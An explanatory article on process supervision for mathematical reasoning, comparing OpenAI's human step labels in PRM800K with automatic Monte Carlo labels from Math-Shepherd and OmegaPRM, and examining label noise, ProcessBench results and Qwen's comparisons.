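# OmegaPRM and the debate on replacing human step labels in process supervision

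## Outcome and process supervision, and OpenAI's human step labels

Process supervision trains language models to reason by marking each step of a written solution. Outcome supervision is simpler and marks only whether the final answer is right. A computer can easily check a final answer against an answer key. Marking steps takes far more work, since a model's solution to one mathematics problem may run to a dozen steps or more, and the dispute is over whether people have to do this work or a machine can. OpenAI paid people to mark the steps in 2023, while Google DeepMind and others have since used language models to compute the marks.

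*A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) divides the sources of step labels into human, automated and semi-automated, and treats the choice among them as a trade-off between fidelity and scale. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) identifies getting reliable labels without exhaustive human work as the central challenge for process supervision, and reports that automatic labels can still be worse than those from people or from a language model asked to judge the steps.

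### A right answer from a wrong step

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) includes a model's solution to a problem about face masks. Tyrion changes his mask twice every time he goes out, and he goes out three times a day. The problem asks how many masks he uses in two days. The model correctly multiplies three by two to get six masks a day. It then writes that "there are 2 days in a day", multiplies six by two, and gets the correct answer of 12.

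Outcome supervision compares the solution's final answer, 12, with the known correct answer, called the reference answer, and passes the solution. Process supervision passes the first step and fails the second. Each mark on a single step is called a step label.

Either kind of label can train a reward model, a separate model that scores solutions. An outcome reward model (ORM) scores a whole solution by how likely its final answer is to be right. A process reward model (PRM) scores each step, and the step scores are then combined into one number. OpenAI multiplies them. If the PRM gives step *t* a probability *p*ₜ of being correct, a solution of *k* steps scores *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₖ, which represents the probability that every step is correct. If the PRM gives the two mask steps 0.98 and 0.10, the solution scores only 0.098. A perfect ORM would score the same solution near 1. In *VersaPRM*,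 Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) prefer the lowest step score, which here would be 0.10.

A common test of a reward model is to let it choose among solutions. In best-of-N, a model writes N solutions and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. Majority voting picks the most common final answer and needs no reward model. Suppose three of five attempts at the mask problem leave out the second day and answer 6, while the other two answer 12. Majority voting returns 6. If a reward model gives the first three attempts 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1 and the other two 0.9 and 0.3, best-of-5 returns 12. Weighted majority voting, which adds up the scores for each answer, also returns 12, with a total of 1.2 against 0.4 for 6.

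### Grade-school mathematics

Uesato and colleagues, at DeepMind, ran the first thorough comparison of the two kinds of supervision on a task in ordinary language. They used GSM8K, a set of 8,500 grade-school word problems that take two to eight steps each, according to *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*. They measured final-answer error, which is the share of problems with a wrong answer. They also measured reasoning error, which they call trace error and define as the share of correctly answered problems in which human raters found at least one wrong step. The mask solution counts only toward reasoning error.

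One model learned from final answers alone, by retraining on its own solutions that reached the correct answer. Another learned to imitate human-written solutions, which Uesato and colleagues classify as process supervision. For each test problem, a model generated 96 solutions, and majority voting or voting weighted by a reward model selected the answer.

| What the model learned from | How the answer is picked | Final-answer error | Reasoning error |
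|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers only | Majority voting | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human-written solutions | Majority voting | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Final answers only | ORM | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Human-written solutions | ORM | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Human-written solutions | PRM | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| Human-written solutions, then an ORM's scores | ORM | 12.7% | 3.4% |
| Human-written solutions, then a PRM's scores | PRM | 12.9% | 3.8% |

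The two methods nearly tie on final answers, but the model trained only on final answers appears to make far more hidden mistakes in its reasoning. The reasoning figures are rough because they come from only 200 problems per model and depend on how the raters' judgments are combined. The 19.8% error rate would be 7.9% if both raters had to agree on an error and 31.7% if one rater were enough.

In the rows that differ only in the reward model, replacing the ORM with a PRM moved final-answer error from 14.8% to 14.1% and reasoning error from 4.4% to 3.5%. Both differences are well within the noise, so human step labels helped very little here. Uesato and colleagues explain this by noting that their ORM, though trained only on final-answer labels, gave scores that agreed with the human step labels 85% of the time and with the final-answer labels only 77% of the time. They suspect that recognizing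 a sound step is easier for a model than working out the answer internally, and they warn that the effect may be specific to mathematics, where a wrong step seldom leads to a right answer. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a method that exploits something similar. A model writes a verdict on every step and on the whole solution, training rewards only the verdict on the whole, and the step verdicts then serve as step labels.

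There was also little human data. After quality checks, the PRM's training set held 1,560 solutions with 9,856 step labels. The PRM also started from the ORM's parameters, so the two models were hardly independent. In the training data, which came from harder problems, raters who labeled the same solution agreed 92% of the time on where the first mistake was. On solutions with correct final answers, agreement fell to 87%, and Cohen's kappa, a measure on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, was only 0.34.

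### How OpenAI collected its labels

In May 2023, OpenAI's *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) revisited the comparison with a stronger model, harder problems and much more human labor. It used MATH, a set of 12,500 problems well above grade-school level. A version of GPT-4 wrote the solutions, one step per line, and people labeled the lines.

Labelers could mark a step as positive (correct and reasonable), negative (incorrect or unreasonable) or neutral. Lightman and colleagues describe neutral as the label for ambiguous steps, such as one that is technically valid but a poor suggestion. The written instructions defined the labels slightly differently, with a neutral step being correct, sensible and easy to check, and a positive step also making progress toward the solution. The neutral label let OpenAI put off deciding how to treat these steps, which it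 eventually counted as positive.

One solution in the released data shows how the labeling worked. The problem is to find the greatest common factor of 20! and 200,000. The model's first two steps restate the task and propose factoring both numbers, and the labeler marked both neutral. The third step gives 200,000 as 2⁵ × 10⁴, which equals 320,000. The labeler marked it negative and stopped, leaving the other thirteen steps unmarked. The labeling took a little over four and a half minutes.

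OpenAI deliberately stopped labeling each solution at its first error to limit how much more information process supervision provides than outcome supervision. For a correct solution, both show that every step is fine. For an incorrect one, both show that a mistake exists, and process supervision adds only its location. Labels beyond the first mistake would have given process supervision a larger advantage. Stopping there also saves work, because without an answer key, a person checking whether a solution is correct has to look for its first mistake anyway.

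OpenAI also chose carefully which solutions people labeled. Labeling obvious errors does little to improve a PRM, so labelers mostly saw "convincing wrong-answer" solutions, which the current PRM scored highly but whose final answers failed the automatic check. The PRM must have misjudged at least one step in each. OpenAI collected these labels in ten rounds, retraining the PRM between rounds and using it to select the next solutions. In an earlier phase, which produced about 5% of the data, people rated several alternatives for every step and spent much of their time on long, dull solutions. Because labelers mostly saw wrong answers, only 14.2% of the labeled solutions end in the correct answer, although 73.1% of the labeled steps are correct.

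The reference answer thus influenced the human labels too. OpenAI used it to identify wrong solutions, which were the ones sent to the labelers. The labelers could also see it while they worked, because it sometimes helped them clear up their own misunderstandings. OpenAI withheld full reference solutions to avoid pushing them toward one particular approach.

To qualify, a labeler marked 30 screening questions and had to agree with the researchers' own labels at least 75% of the time, which is not an especially high bar. OpenAI also included 10 to 20 unannounced test problems in each round of work and dropped labelers whose quality fell too far. Zeng and colleagues put the accuracy of the finished data at around 80%. This is a loose figure that rests on an online discussion, but it is a reason not to treat human step labels as ground truth when judging automatic ones.

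After filtering, the dataset, PRM800K, contains about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. That is roughly 80 times as many step labels as Uesato and colleagues had used. The raw release has 1,085,590 labels on 101,599 solutions.

### What the labels bought

The 12,000 problems included 4,500 from MATH's official test set, which left 500 for testing. GPT-4 wrote up to 1,860 solutions to each of the 500, and a reward model picked one. Lightman and colleagues then ran a similar test, with 100 solutions per problem, on questions from recent American exams: Advanced Placement (AP) papers in three subjects and the AMC mathematics competitions. GPT-4 could not have memorized these questions because the exams appeared after OpenAI assembled the model's training data. The MATH figures for the ORM and majority voting come from the conference version of the paper (Lightman, Kosaraju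 and colleagues, 2024).

| Test | Problems | PRM | ORM | Majority voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, held-out problems | 500 | 78.2% | 72.4% | 69.6% |
| AP Calculus | 45 | 86.7% | 68.9% | 80.0% |
| AP Chemistry | 60 | 80.0% | 68.9% | 71.7% |
| AP Physics | 45 | 86.7% | 77.8% | 82.2% |
| AMC 10 and 12 | 84 | 53.2% | 49.1% | 32.8% |
| All exams together | 234 | 72.9% | 63.8% | 61.3% |

(The text of the paper speaks of 224 exam questions, but the rows add up to 234.)

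The PRM comes first in every row. On MATH, its lead also widened as the number of solutions grew, which matters because a longer list gives a reward model more chances to pick a bad solution. On the easiest fifth of the problems, the ORM did slightly worse with more solutions to choose from, while the PRM held steady. The exam results are weaker evidence than the totals suggest. On the three AP papers, the PRM beat majority voting by only about three, five and two problems. The ORM did worse than majority voting on all three, so its small overall lead over voting comes entirely from the AMC.

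A score of 78.2% is no longer high. The 500 problems became a standard test called MATH-500, which *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (Wang, Dravid and colleagues, 2026) still uses. But Vals AI's *MATH 500* (2026) records 96.4% for Gemini 3 Pro, and the company has retired the test as saturated. The 2023 result is still interesting because of the gap between the columns.

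### A model in place of the labelers

We can't tell from these numbers alone whether the step labels caused the gap, because the PRM and ORM were trained on different data. The PRM learned from PRM800K, which is heavily weighted toward convincing wrong answers. The ORM learned from 100 randomly drawn solutions per problem, a set about ten times larger that shared no solutions with PRM800K. Training the ORM on PRM800K's solutions would also have been unfair, because so few of them end in a right answer, and mixing in random solutions did not help. The automatic check had also passed some solutions that reached the right answer through bad reasoning, as in the Tyrion example, and these may have harmed the ORM.

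A clean comparison needs the same solutions with different labels, in many sizes of dataset, and human labelers were too expensive for that. So Lightman and colleagues let the large PRM do the labeling. They took small models, pretrained with about 200 times less compute than GPT-4, and drew between 1 and 200 solutions per problem from one of them. Each set of solutions then got labels in three ways:

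- Step labels from the large PRM, up to the first error. A step counted as wrong if the large PRM gave it more than a 20% chance of being negative, a low threshold that made up for its slight lean toward approval.
- One label per solution from the large PRM, which passed a solution only if every step passed.
- One label per solution from the automatic check of the final answer.

The small PRM trained on step labels beat both small ORMs at every dataset size. The ORM trained on the large PRM's whole-solution labels did noticeably better than the one trained on final-answer checks, which fits the suspicion that those checks reward bad reasoning when it reaches the right answer. Lightman and colleagues consider the large PRM's labels the more relevant baseline because they think MATH exaggerates the problem of lucky answers, but they leave the choice to the reader.

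The experiment also suggests why DeepMind had found a tie. In the small-scale curves, a little process supervision performs about as well as a lot of outcome supervision, and process supervision pulls ahead as the number of step labels grows. Lightman and colleagues add that Uesato and colleagues' process supervision had reached its results with less data, whereas Uesato and colleagues say outcome supervision needs less labeling. Both can be right, because the first claim counts training data and the second counts human labeling. The DeepMind PRM learned from 1,560 solutions and the ORM from 96 samples per problem, but nobody had to read the ORM's samples.

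Lightman and colleagues say process supervision works better because it shows where the error is. Most solutions to a hard problem contain a mistake somewhere, so labeling one "wrong" adds little information, and an ORM has to learn to locate the mistake without being shown it. This explanation concerns which feedback is easier to learn from in practice. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) prove in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* that in principle, given data with good enough coverage, reinforcement learning from outcomes is statistically no harder than learning from process feedback, up to factors polynomial in the number of steps. They attribute any observed gap to the algorithms. Polynomial factors can be large, and Lightman and colleagues trained only reward models, with no reinforcement learning, so the theorem does not overturn their result, but it does make it risky to assume the gap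 holds generally.

All the small-scale evidence for process supervision therefore rests on step labels that no person wrote. The large PRM that supplied them made mistakes. In one problem, Alice moves a ball from her bag to Bob's, and Bob then returns one at random. The solution overlooks that Bob now has two balls of the same color to choose from, and the large PRM missed the mistake. Its labels were still good enough to train better small models, as measured by final answers. But it had been trained on 800,000 human judgments, and the same paper states that there is "no simple way to automate process supervision". Later that year, Math-Shepherd replaced the human judgments with Monte Carlo labels, which come from having a model finish the solution many times from a given step.

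## How Math-Shepherd and OmegaPRM label steps without people

*Math-Shepherd* (2023), by Peiyi Wang and colleagues, defines the quality of a reasoning step as its potential to lead to the correct answer. A computer can estimate this potential without understanding the step. A language model called the completer takes the problem and the solution through that step, then finishes the solution several times. A program compares the final answer of each completion, called a rollout, with the reference answer.

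Suppose the completer produces N rollouts after a step and their final answers are a₁, a₂, …, a_N, while the reference answer is a\*. These results can give two kinds of step label:

- The hard label is 1 if at least one aⱼ equals a\*, and 0 if none does.
- The soft label is the number of aⱼ that equal a\*, divided by N.

The hard label is 1 if at least one rollout reaches the right answer, while the soft label is the fraction of rollouts that do. If two of eight succeed, the hard label is 1 and the soft label is 0.25. Neither label measures whether the reasoning in the step is valid. In the mask problem, the false second step already arrives at 12, so most rollouts from it would end in the right answer and its hard label would be 1.

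Peiyi Wang's team used LLemma-7B, an open model trained for mathematics, as the completer, with eight rollouts per step. To check the labels, they marked 160 steps from GSM8K by hand. With four rollouts per step, the hard labels agreed with 86% of these marks. Agreement fell as the number of rollouts grew, because each extra attempt gives the completer another chance to reach the correct answer despite a bad step. With only 160 steps, the 86% could easily be off by five points, but a later check found a similar figure. *SPARE* (2025), which proposes a more efficient way of labeling, reports 87.3% for its own version of the rollout method on 30 hand-labeled GSM8K examples. Both figures are for grade-school problems, which are relatively easy for a completer.

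The team also reported that a PRM trained on their labels beat one trained on OpenAI's PRM800K. They attributed this to two differences between the datasets. GPT-4 wrote the solutions in PRM800K, which look different from the open-model solutions that the PRMs had to judge in this test. Their own dataset was also about four times larger. Neither difference implies that the automatic labels were more accurate than the human ones. *Math-Shepherd* acknowledges that the mismatch in solutions may have made PRM800K ineffective in this test, so the comparison doesn't show how label noise affected the result.

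Researchers at Google and the University of California, San Diego had the same idea independently. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-step Problem Solving Through a Verifier*, call their version MiPS and train the PRM to predict the soft label instead of Math-Shepherd's hard one. They also compared ways to combine step scores into a score for the whole solution. OpenAI's rule of multiplying the scores and Math-Shepherd's rule of taking the lowest both worked poorly on MiPS labels, and taking the highest did much better. They explain that an imperfect completer often fails to finish from a good step, so a low score is less informative than a high one, although taking the highest means that a solution with one excellent step and one disastrous step would score well. On GSM8K with three 7-billion-parameter models, soft labels with the highest score came first every time (80.3% with the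 strongest model), and hard labels with the lowest score came second (79.2%). The best scoring rule thus depends on the kind of label, which complicates any comparison that applies one rule to every dataset.

### Finding the first error by halving

Both methods use a lot of compute because they run rollouts after every step. In June 2024, Luo, Liu and colleagues proposed OmegaPRM, which uses less, in *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision*. They revised the paper that December.

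Liangchen Luo and Yinxiao Liu are the equal lead contributors to the OmegaPRM paper, and Abhinav Rastogi is the last of its twelve authors (some copies leave out Meiqi Guo and list eleven). The paper doesn't say who contributed which idea, so its claims should be credited to the whole group. Rastogi also co-wrote *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023), in which Lee, Phatale and colleagues compared AI feedback with human preferences. They found that the two worked about equally well for summaries and helpful dialogue, and that AI feedback produced more harmless responses. Rastogi was later a core contributor to *Magistral* (2025), a reasoning model from the French company Mistral. Its training uses no step labels and rewards mathematical solutions mainly for a final answer that matches the reference.

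OmegaPRM builds on a point made by Lightman and colleagues, that labels up to the first error are enough to train a PRM. To find that error in a solution with a wrong final answer, the completer runs rollouts from the middle of the solution. If any rollout succeeds, the first half counts as correct and the search moves to the second half. If none succeeds, the error is probably in the first half. The search keeps halving the suspect part until one step is left.

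Luo and colleagues illustrate this with a solution whose seventh step is the first wrong one. If it has eight steps, the search goes as follows:

| Rollouts start after | Success rate | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Step 4 | 0.25 | Steps 1 to 4 pass, so the error is in steps 5 to 8 |
| Step 6 | 0.5 | Steps 5 and 6 pass, so the error is in step 7 or 8 |
| Step 7 | 0 | Step 7 is the first error |

With eight rollouts per check, the search takes 24 rollouts for an eight-step solution, while testing every step takes 64. The difference grows with the length of the solution. For 16 steps, testing every step takes 128 rollouts, while the search narrows 16 candidates to eight, four, two and then one, which takes four checks, or about 32 rollouts. In general, with *k* rollouts per check and *M* steps, the number of rollouts grows with *k* log *M* for the search and with *kM* for testing every step.

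OmegaPRM's binary search relies on correct checks. One mistaken check can send the rest of the search into the wrong half of the solution, whereas a mistaken label in Math-Shepherd affects only that step.

Luo and colleagues also let a step be any run of consecutive tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads and writes), rather than the usual line of text. They aim to cut each solution into 16 pieces, so the search stops when a piece is shorter than a sixteenth of the average solution. They had noticed that many of Math-Shepherd's line-based steps were not coherent units, and guessed that a PRM does not need coherent steps.

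### Reusing the rollouts

A single search produces many rollouts, which OmegaPRM stores in a tree rather than discarding. The root is the question, and every other node is a partial solution. Each branch is one or more consecutive steps. The search in the table adds three nodes in a row, after steps 4, 6 and 7. Only the last branch covers a single step, so only that branch can directly serve as a training example for the PRM.

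The rollouts from steps 4 and 6 are still useful. Half of the rollouts from step 6 failed, so each failed rollout contains a mistake somewhere after the steps that passed. The algorithm can pick one and search it for its first error, which adds a new branch to the tree. It keeps a pool of rollouts for this purpose, all from partial solutions where some rollouts succeeded and others failed. It leaves out the rollouts from step 7 because none succeeded.

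OmegaPRM adapts Monte Carlo tree search, which Google DeepMind used in its Go programs. A Go position has at most 361 moves, but a language model can continue a solution in endless ways, so OmegaPRM treats the rollouts it has sampled as the available moves.

To choose the next rollout to search, the algorithm favors wrong answers that the model should have avoided. This borrows from OpenAI's preference for showing labelers convincing wrong answers, which Lightman and colleagues estimated, from small-scale experiments, made the data about 2.6 times as efficient. Where OpenAI went by its PRM's scores, OmegaPRM uses the success rate at the point where the rollout began. If MC(*s*) is that success rate for partial solution *s*, and len(*r*) is the length of rollout *r* in tokens, the rollout's score is

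Q(*s*, *r*) = α^(1 − MC(*s*)) × β^(len(*r*)/L), with α = 0.5, β = 0.9 and L = 500.

A failed rollout that has 500 tokens and began where 75% of rollouts succeeded scores 0.5^0.25 × 0.9^1 ≈ 0.76. One that has 250 tokens and began where 25% succeeded scores 0.5^0.75 × 0.9^0.5 ≈ 0.56. The first scores higher despite being twice as long, and it would score lower only if it grew past about 1,900 tokens, so the length penalty is quite mild at these settings.

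If the algorithm used only Q, it might keep returning to the same part of the tree. It therefore adds a bonus for partial solutions it has seldom visited, equal to 0.125 × √(total visits) ÷ (1 + visits to this one). Suppose there have been 16 visits in all, three to the first rollout's starting point and none to the second's. The bonuses are 0.125 and 0.5, which bring the totals to about 0.88 and 1.06, so the algorithm picks the second rollout instead of the first. It searches up to 100 times per question.

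Before building any trees, Luo and colleagues sampled 32 solutions to each of the 12,000 training questions and removed the questions the model always or never got right. This filter reduces two kinds of mislabeling but cannot eliminate them. All rollouts may fail on a very hard question even after a correct step, and the model may recover from a wrong step on a very easy question, which makes the step look correct.

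The search uses the hard criterion, since one success is enough to pass a step, but the main PRM is trained on soft labels. On a small test set, the PRM trained on soft labels classified 70.1% of steps correctly, compared with 63.3% for hard labels and 64.2% for training on pairs of alternative next steps. The paper doesn't explain how the true labels for this test set were established, so it is hard to know how reliable the difference is.

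The claimed efficiency gain is much larger. With the same computing budget, testing every step produced 200,000 data points and OmegaPRM produced 15 million, 75 times as many. Luo and colleagues trained on a random 1.5 million of these, and they don't break down the 75-fold gain. Binary search could account for a factor of about four in a 16-step solution, if steps it never tested directly also count as labeled. The remaining factor of nearly 19 would have to come from reusing rollouts and from any difference in what counts as a data point. Data points from one tree also share much of their text, so 15 million of them are worth less than 15 million labels on unrelated solutions.

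### OmegaPRM against human labels

In the headline result, Google's Gemini Pro rose from about 51% to 69.4% on MATH. The 51% is for single attempts after some fine-tuning on mathematics, while the 69.4% is on MATH500, with 64 attempts per problem and majority voting weighted by the PRM's scores. Plain majority voting over 64 attempts already gave 67.2%, so most of the gain did not come from process supervision.

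Luo and colleagues compared several sources of step labels, using both Gemini Pro and the open model Gemma 2 27B to write the solutions:

| Source of step labels for the PRM | Gemini Pro, MATH500 | Gemini Pro, GSM8K | Gemma 2 27B, MATH500 | Gemma 2 27B, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (majority voting) | 67.2% | 92.7% | 54.7% | 90.6% |
| Math-Shepherd, public data | 67.2% | 92.7% | 57.4% | 90.5% |
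| Math-Shepherd's method, run with Gemini | 67.2% | 91.8% | 55.2% | 91.4% |
| PRM800K (human labels) | 67.6% | 92.9% | 57.2% | 91.7% |
| OmegaPRM | 69.4% | 93.6% | 58.2% | 92.2% |

The scores are now out of date, but the differences between the rows still matter. OmegaPRM leads human labels by 1.8 points with Gemini Pro and one point with Gemma, or nine and five problems out of 500. On GSM8K, the leads are 0.7 and 0.5 points, or about nine and seven problems out of 1,319.

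Those margins are small. A score near 68% on 500 problems has a standard error of about two points, although comparing two PRMs on the same problems removes some of that noise. The paper plots how much the results vary with the choice of sampled solutions, but not how much they would vary with different test problems. OmegaPRM comes first in all four columns, which is some evidence that it is better, but the columns are far from independent because they use the same labeling method and the same two test sets.

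Even if the lead is real, the labeler was not the only thing that changed:

| | PRM800K | OmegaPRM |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the labels | People | Rollouts |
| Model that wrote the solutions | GPT-4 | Gemini Pro, for the Gemini experiments |
| Number of step labels | About 800,000 | 1.5 million |
| Division into steps | Line breaks | About 16 pieces per solution |

The source model may matter a great deal. OpenAI's PRM beat majority voting by 8.6 points on GPT-4's solutions, but here a PRM trained on PRM800K beat it by only 0.4 points on Gemini Pro's solutions. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because OpenAI used a different base model for its PRM and many more solutions per problem. Still, the drop fits the explanation in *Math-Shepherd* that PRM800K suits GPT-4's solutions best. However, Wang, Li and colleagues found that a PRM trained on one model's solutions could also judge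 those of a different, more capable model.

The scoring rule may also have distorted the comparison. Luo and colleagues multiplied the step scores for every dataset, because OpenAI had found little difference between multiplying them and taking the lowest. But OpenAI had used human labels, and the MiPS study, which shares two authors with the OmegaPRM paper, had found that both rules work poorly with Monte Carlo labels. A different rule might have increased OmegaPRM's lead or changed the order of the other rows.

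The fairest test of the algorithm is against Math-Shepherd's method run with Gemini, since the same model supplied the solutions and rollouts for both. OmegaPRM leads by 2.2 points on MATH500 with Gemini Pro, or 11 problems, but this compares two automatic methods. Comparing automatic labels with human ones would require paying people to mark Gemini's solutions, in the same pieces and the same quantity, and training a second PRM on their labels. Luo and colleagues did not do this and leave a comprehensive comparison to future research.

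An independent test casts some doubt on OmegaPRM's lead over Math-Shepherd too. In *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026) trained small PRMs with both methods and measured how well they found the first error in solutions from ProcessBench, where the first error, if any, is known. The score combines accuracy on correct and incorrect solutions. With a 7-billion-parameter model from the Qwen family, OmegaPRM averaged 30.8 and Math-Shepherd 27.8. OmegaPRM did better on the three harder sets of problems but much worse on GSM8K, where it scored 44.8 against Math-Shepherd's 59.2.

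They then used the PRMs for best-of-N selection on MATH-500, with solutions from three other models. OmegaPRM averaged 46.1% and Math-Shepherd 53.8%, while majority voting got 50.2%. Most of OmegaPRM's shortfall came from solutions by Mistral-7B, the weakest of the three models. Given 64 of these solutions per problem, OmegaPRM picked a correct one for 17.2% of the problems and Math-Shepherd for 33.2%. With solutions from Qwen2.5-7B, the scores were much closer, at 68.4% and 69.6%.

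This is not a straightforward failure to replicate. Google has released no official code for OmegaPRM, so Jia, Fang and colleagues used a third-party version. They were also promoting a rival method, which outperformed both. They used the PRM to pick a single solution, whereas Luo and colleagues used it to weight votes, which protects against an occasional absurdly high score. Still, the PRM that was better on average at finding the first error was worse at choosing an answer, so a good score on one task is weak evidence about the other.

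## What Monte Carlo labels measure, and how noisy they are

A Monte Carlo label records whether a particular completer can still reach the reference answer after a step, which is different from whether the step is valid. Critics object that Math-Shepherd and OmegaPRM treat the two as the same. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) distinguish a PRM, which should judge the current step, from a value model, which predicts whether the solution will end in the right answer. They argue in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* that training a PRM on Monte Carlo labels actually produces a value model.

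*Athena* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of how the label depends on the completer. The problem asks for the smallest possible sum of two perfect squares that differ by 133, and the solution so far has wrongly factored 133 as 13 × 10. A weak completer continued from this step to a wrong answer. A strong one found that the two square roots would not be whole numbers, tried 19 × 7 instead, and reached the correct answer, 205. The false step would therefore pass if the strong completer were used to label it, but not if the weak one were.

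### Two kinds of wrong label

Suppose a step is correct, but the problem is so hard that the completer finishes correctly only 10% of the time. There is a 43% chance (0.9⁸) that all eight rollouts fail and the step gets a hard label of 0. If a step is wrong but the completer recovers from it 20% of the time, there is an 83% chance (1 − 0.8⁸) that at least one of eight rollouts succeeds and the step gets a 1.

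Running more rollouts reduces one error and increases the other:

| Rollouts per step | Sound step marked wrong | False step marked right |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 66% | 59% |
| 8 | 43% | 83% |
| 16 | 19% | 97% |
| 32 | 3% | 99.9% |

A stricter rule doesn't help here. If a step needed two successes out of eight, the false step would still pass 50% of the time and the sound one only 19%. Zhang and colleagues tried thresholds from 1/8 to 7/8 and got worse PRMs as the threshold rose. Soft labels would also favor the false step, averaging 0.2 for it and 0.1 for the sound one. But the two steps would normally come from different problems, so a label that adjusted for problem difficulty could do better.

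Either error can also send OmegaPRM's binary search into the wrong half of a solution. Take the eight-step solution from earlier, whose first error is step 7. The search begins with eight rollouts after step 4. If the completer has a 10% chance of reaching the correct answer from there, all eight fail 43% of the time. The search then moves to steps 1 to 4 and labels a correct step as the first error, without ever testing steps 5 to 8. If step 3 is wrong instead, and the completer still reaches the correct answer 20% of the time, at least one of the eight rollouts succeeds 83% of the time, and the search looks for the first error in steps 5 to 8.

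Luo and colleagues trained their main PRM on soft labels, which only partly limits the damage. In the first case, the soft label after step 4 is 0 instead of 0.1, a small error in the estimated success rate. But the search has already gone the wrong way, and later searches won't start from that point because none of its rollouts succeeded.

### ProcessBench

Testing whether a PRM can find errors requires solutions whose first error is known. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) provides 3,400 labelled solutions, written by twelve open models to problems from GSM8K, MATH and two olympiad-level sets, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. Experts with doctoral-level knowledge of mathematics marked the first wrong step or judged the whole solution correct. Three experts read each solution, and up to two more joined if they disagreed. If no three agreed, the solution was discarded. About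 30% of solutions were dropped during annotation, so the benchmark probably leaves out many of the most debatable cases.

A PRM has to find the same first error, or pass the solution if there is none. Its F1 score is the harmonic mean of its accuracy on flawed solutions and its accuracy on correct ones. A PRM that passes everything scores 0, because it finds no errors. A PRM that finds the first error in 48.0% of flawed solutions and passes 90.1% of correct ones scores 62.6.

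Among solutions with correct final answers, the experts also found an error in 3.5% for GSM8K, 18.8% for MATH, 32.2% for OlympiadBench and 51.8% for Omni-MATH. Uesato and colleagues had remarked that in mathematics a wrong step seldom leads to a right answer, and Monte Carlo labels rely on this. It holds for grade-school problems but clearly not for olympiad ones.

*SCAN* (Ding, Shi and colleagues, 2025) checked Monte Carlo labels against ProcessBench, using four open completers and eight rollouts per step. The results were roughly what the arithmetic predicts. Labels that placed the first error too early came mostly from questions the completer seldom solved. With the stronger Qwen completer, labels that placed the error too late came mostly from questions that model usually solved, but with Llama they were spread more evenly.

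Estimates of the overall error rate vary a lot. In *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026) found that hard labels agreed with PRM800K's human labels only 61% to 67% of the time, depending on which of seven models they used. A 32-billion-parameter model did slightly worse than a 1.5-billion-parameter one trained for mathematics. Wang, Liu and colleagues found 78.2% agreement with PRM800K's labels when they used a weak completer and 83.4% when they used a strong one, but they tested only 50 questions. Some of the disagreement must be human error, given the doubts about PRM800K's accuracy. Even so, the 86% that Math-Shepherd reported for grade-school problems looks optimistic for harder ones.

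### The Qwen comparison

Zhang and colleagues, who work on Alibaba's Qwen models, first followed the Math-Shepherd recipe. They took about 500,000 questions with reference answers, sampled six to eight solutions to each, and ran eight rollouts per step. The resulting PRMs did no better than majority voting in best-of-8 selection.

They then trained the same 7-billion-parameter model on step labels from different sources. The best-of-8 figures are averages over seven test sets:

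| Source of step labels | Training samples | Best-of-8 accuracy | ProcessBench F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo, public Math-Shepherd data | 440,000 | 64.3% | 28.9 |
| Monte Carlo, Qwen's data | 860,000 | 65.9% | 40.1 |
| Model judge, Qwen's data | 860,000 | 65.3% | 46.5 |
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 64.9% | 56.5 |
| None (majority voting) | – | 66.2% | – |

The model judge was Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a general language model that read each solution and assessed its steps directly. The model trained on human labels was the best at finding errors, though it had the least training data. In best-of-8, it ranked below the models trained on Qwen's Monte Carlo labels and on the judge's labels. (It is described as last in the paper's text, but the model trained on the Math-Shepherd data has a lower score in the table.) The best-of-8 scores are all within 1.6 points of each other, while the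 F1 scores for finding errors differ by almost 28 points.

The judge's labels and Qwen's Monte Carlo labels are the easiest to compare, because both cover the same 860,000 solutions. The judge's labels give an F1 6.4 points higher. The human labels cover different solutions, so the size of their lead is harder to interpret. PRM800K contains only MATH problems and GPT-4's solutions, which should have been a disadvantage, but it also has an unusually large share of convincing wrong answers, which are useful for training a model to find errors.

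The Monte Carlo PRM was weak on hard problems. It beat the PRM trained on human labels on GSM8K, 74.0 to 68.2, but lost on OlympiadBench, 19.4 to 50.7. On OlympiadBench, it accepted only 41.3% of the fully correct solutions, compared with 87.3% for the human-label PRM. Monte Carlo labels mark sound steps as wrong whenever the completer can't finish the problem, so one would expect a PRM trained on them to reject many correct solutions.

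The two rankings differ because Best-of-N checks only the final answer. A PRM gains nothing by noticing that a right answer rests on a bad step, and its score can fall if it then chooses a solution with a wrong answer. ProcessBench has 521 solutions with right answers and wrong steps. Averaged over the four problem sets, the PRM trained on Math-Shepherd data found the error in 3.8% of them, and the one trained on human labels found it in 38.2%. Zhang and colleagues also found that several public PRMs, including Math-Shepherd's, gave their lowest score to the final step in more than 40% of solutions. That step usually contains the answer, so these PRMs were behaving partly like ORMs.

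Zhang and colleagues scored each answer by multiplying its step scores for every PRM in the table, but they found that PRMs trained on Monte Carlo labels choose answers better when only the last step's score counts. The best-of-8 column therefore probably understates how useful these labels are for choosing answers.

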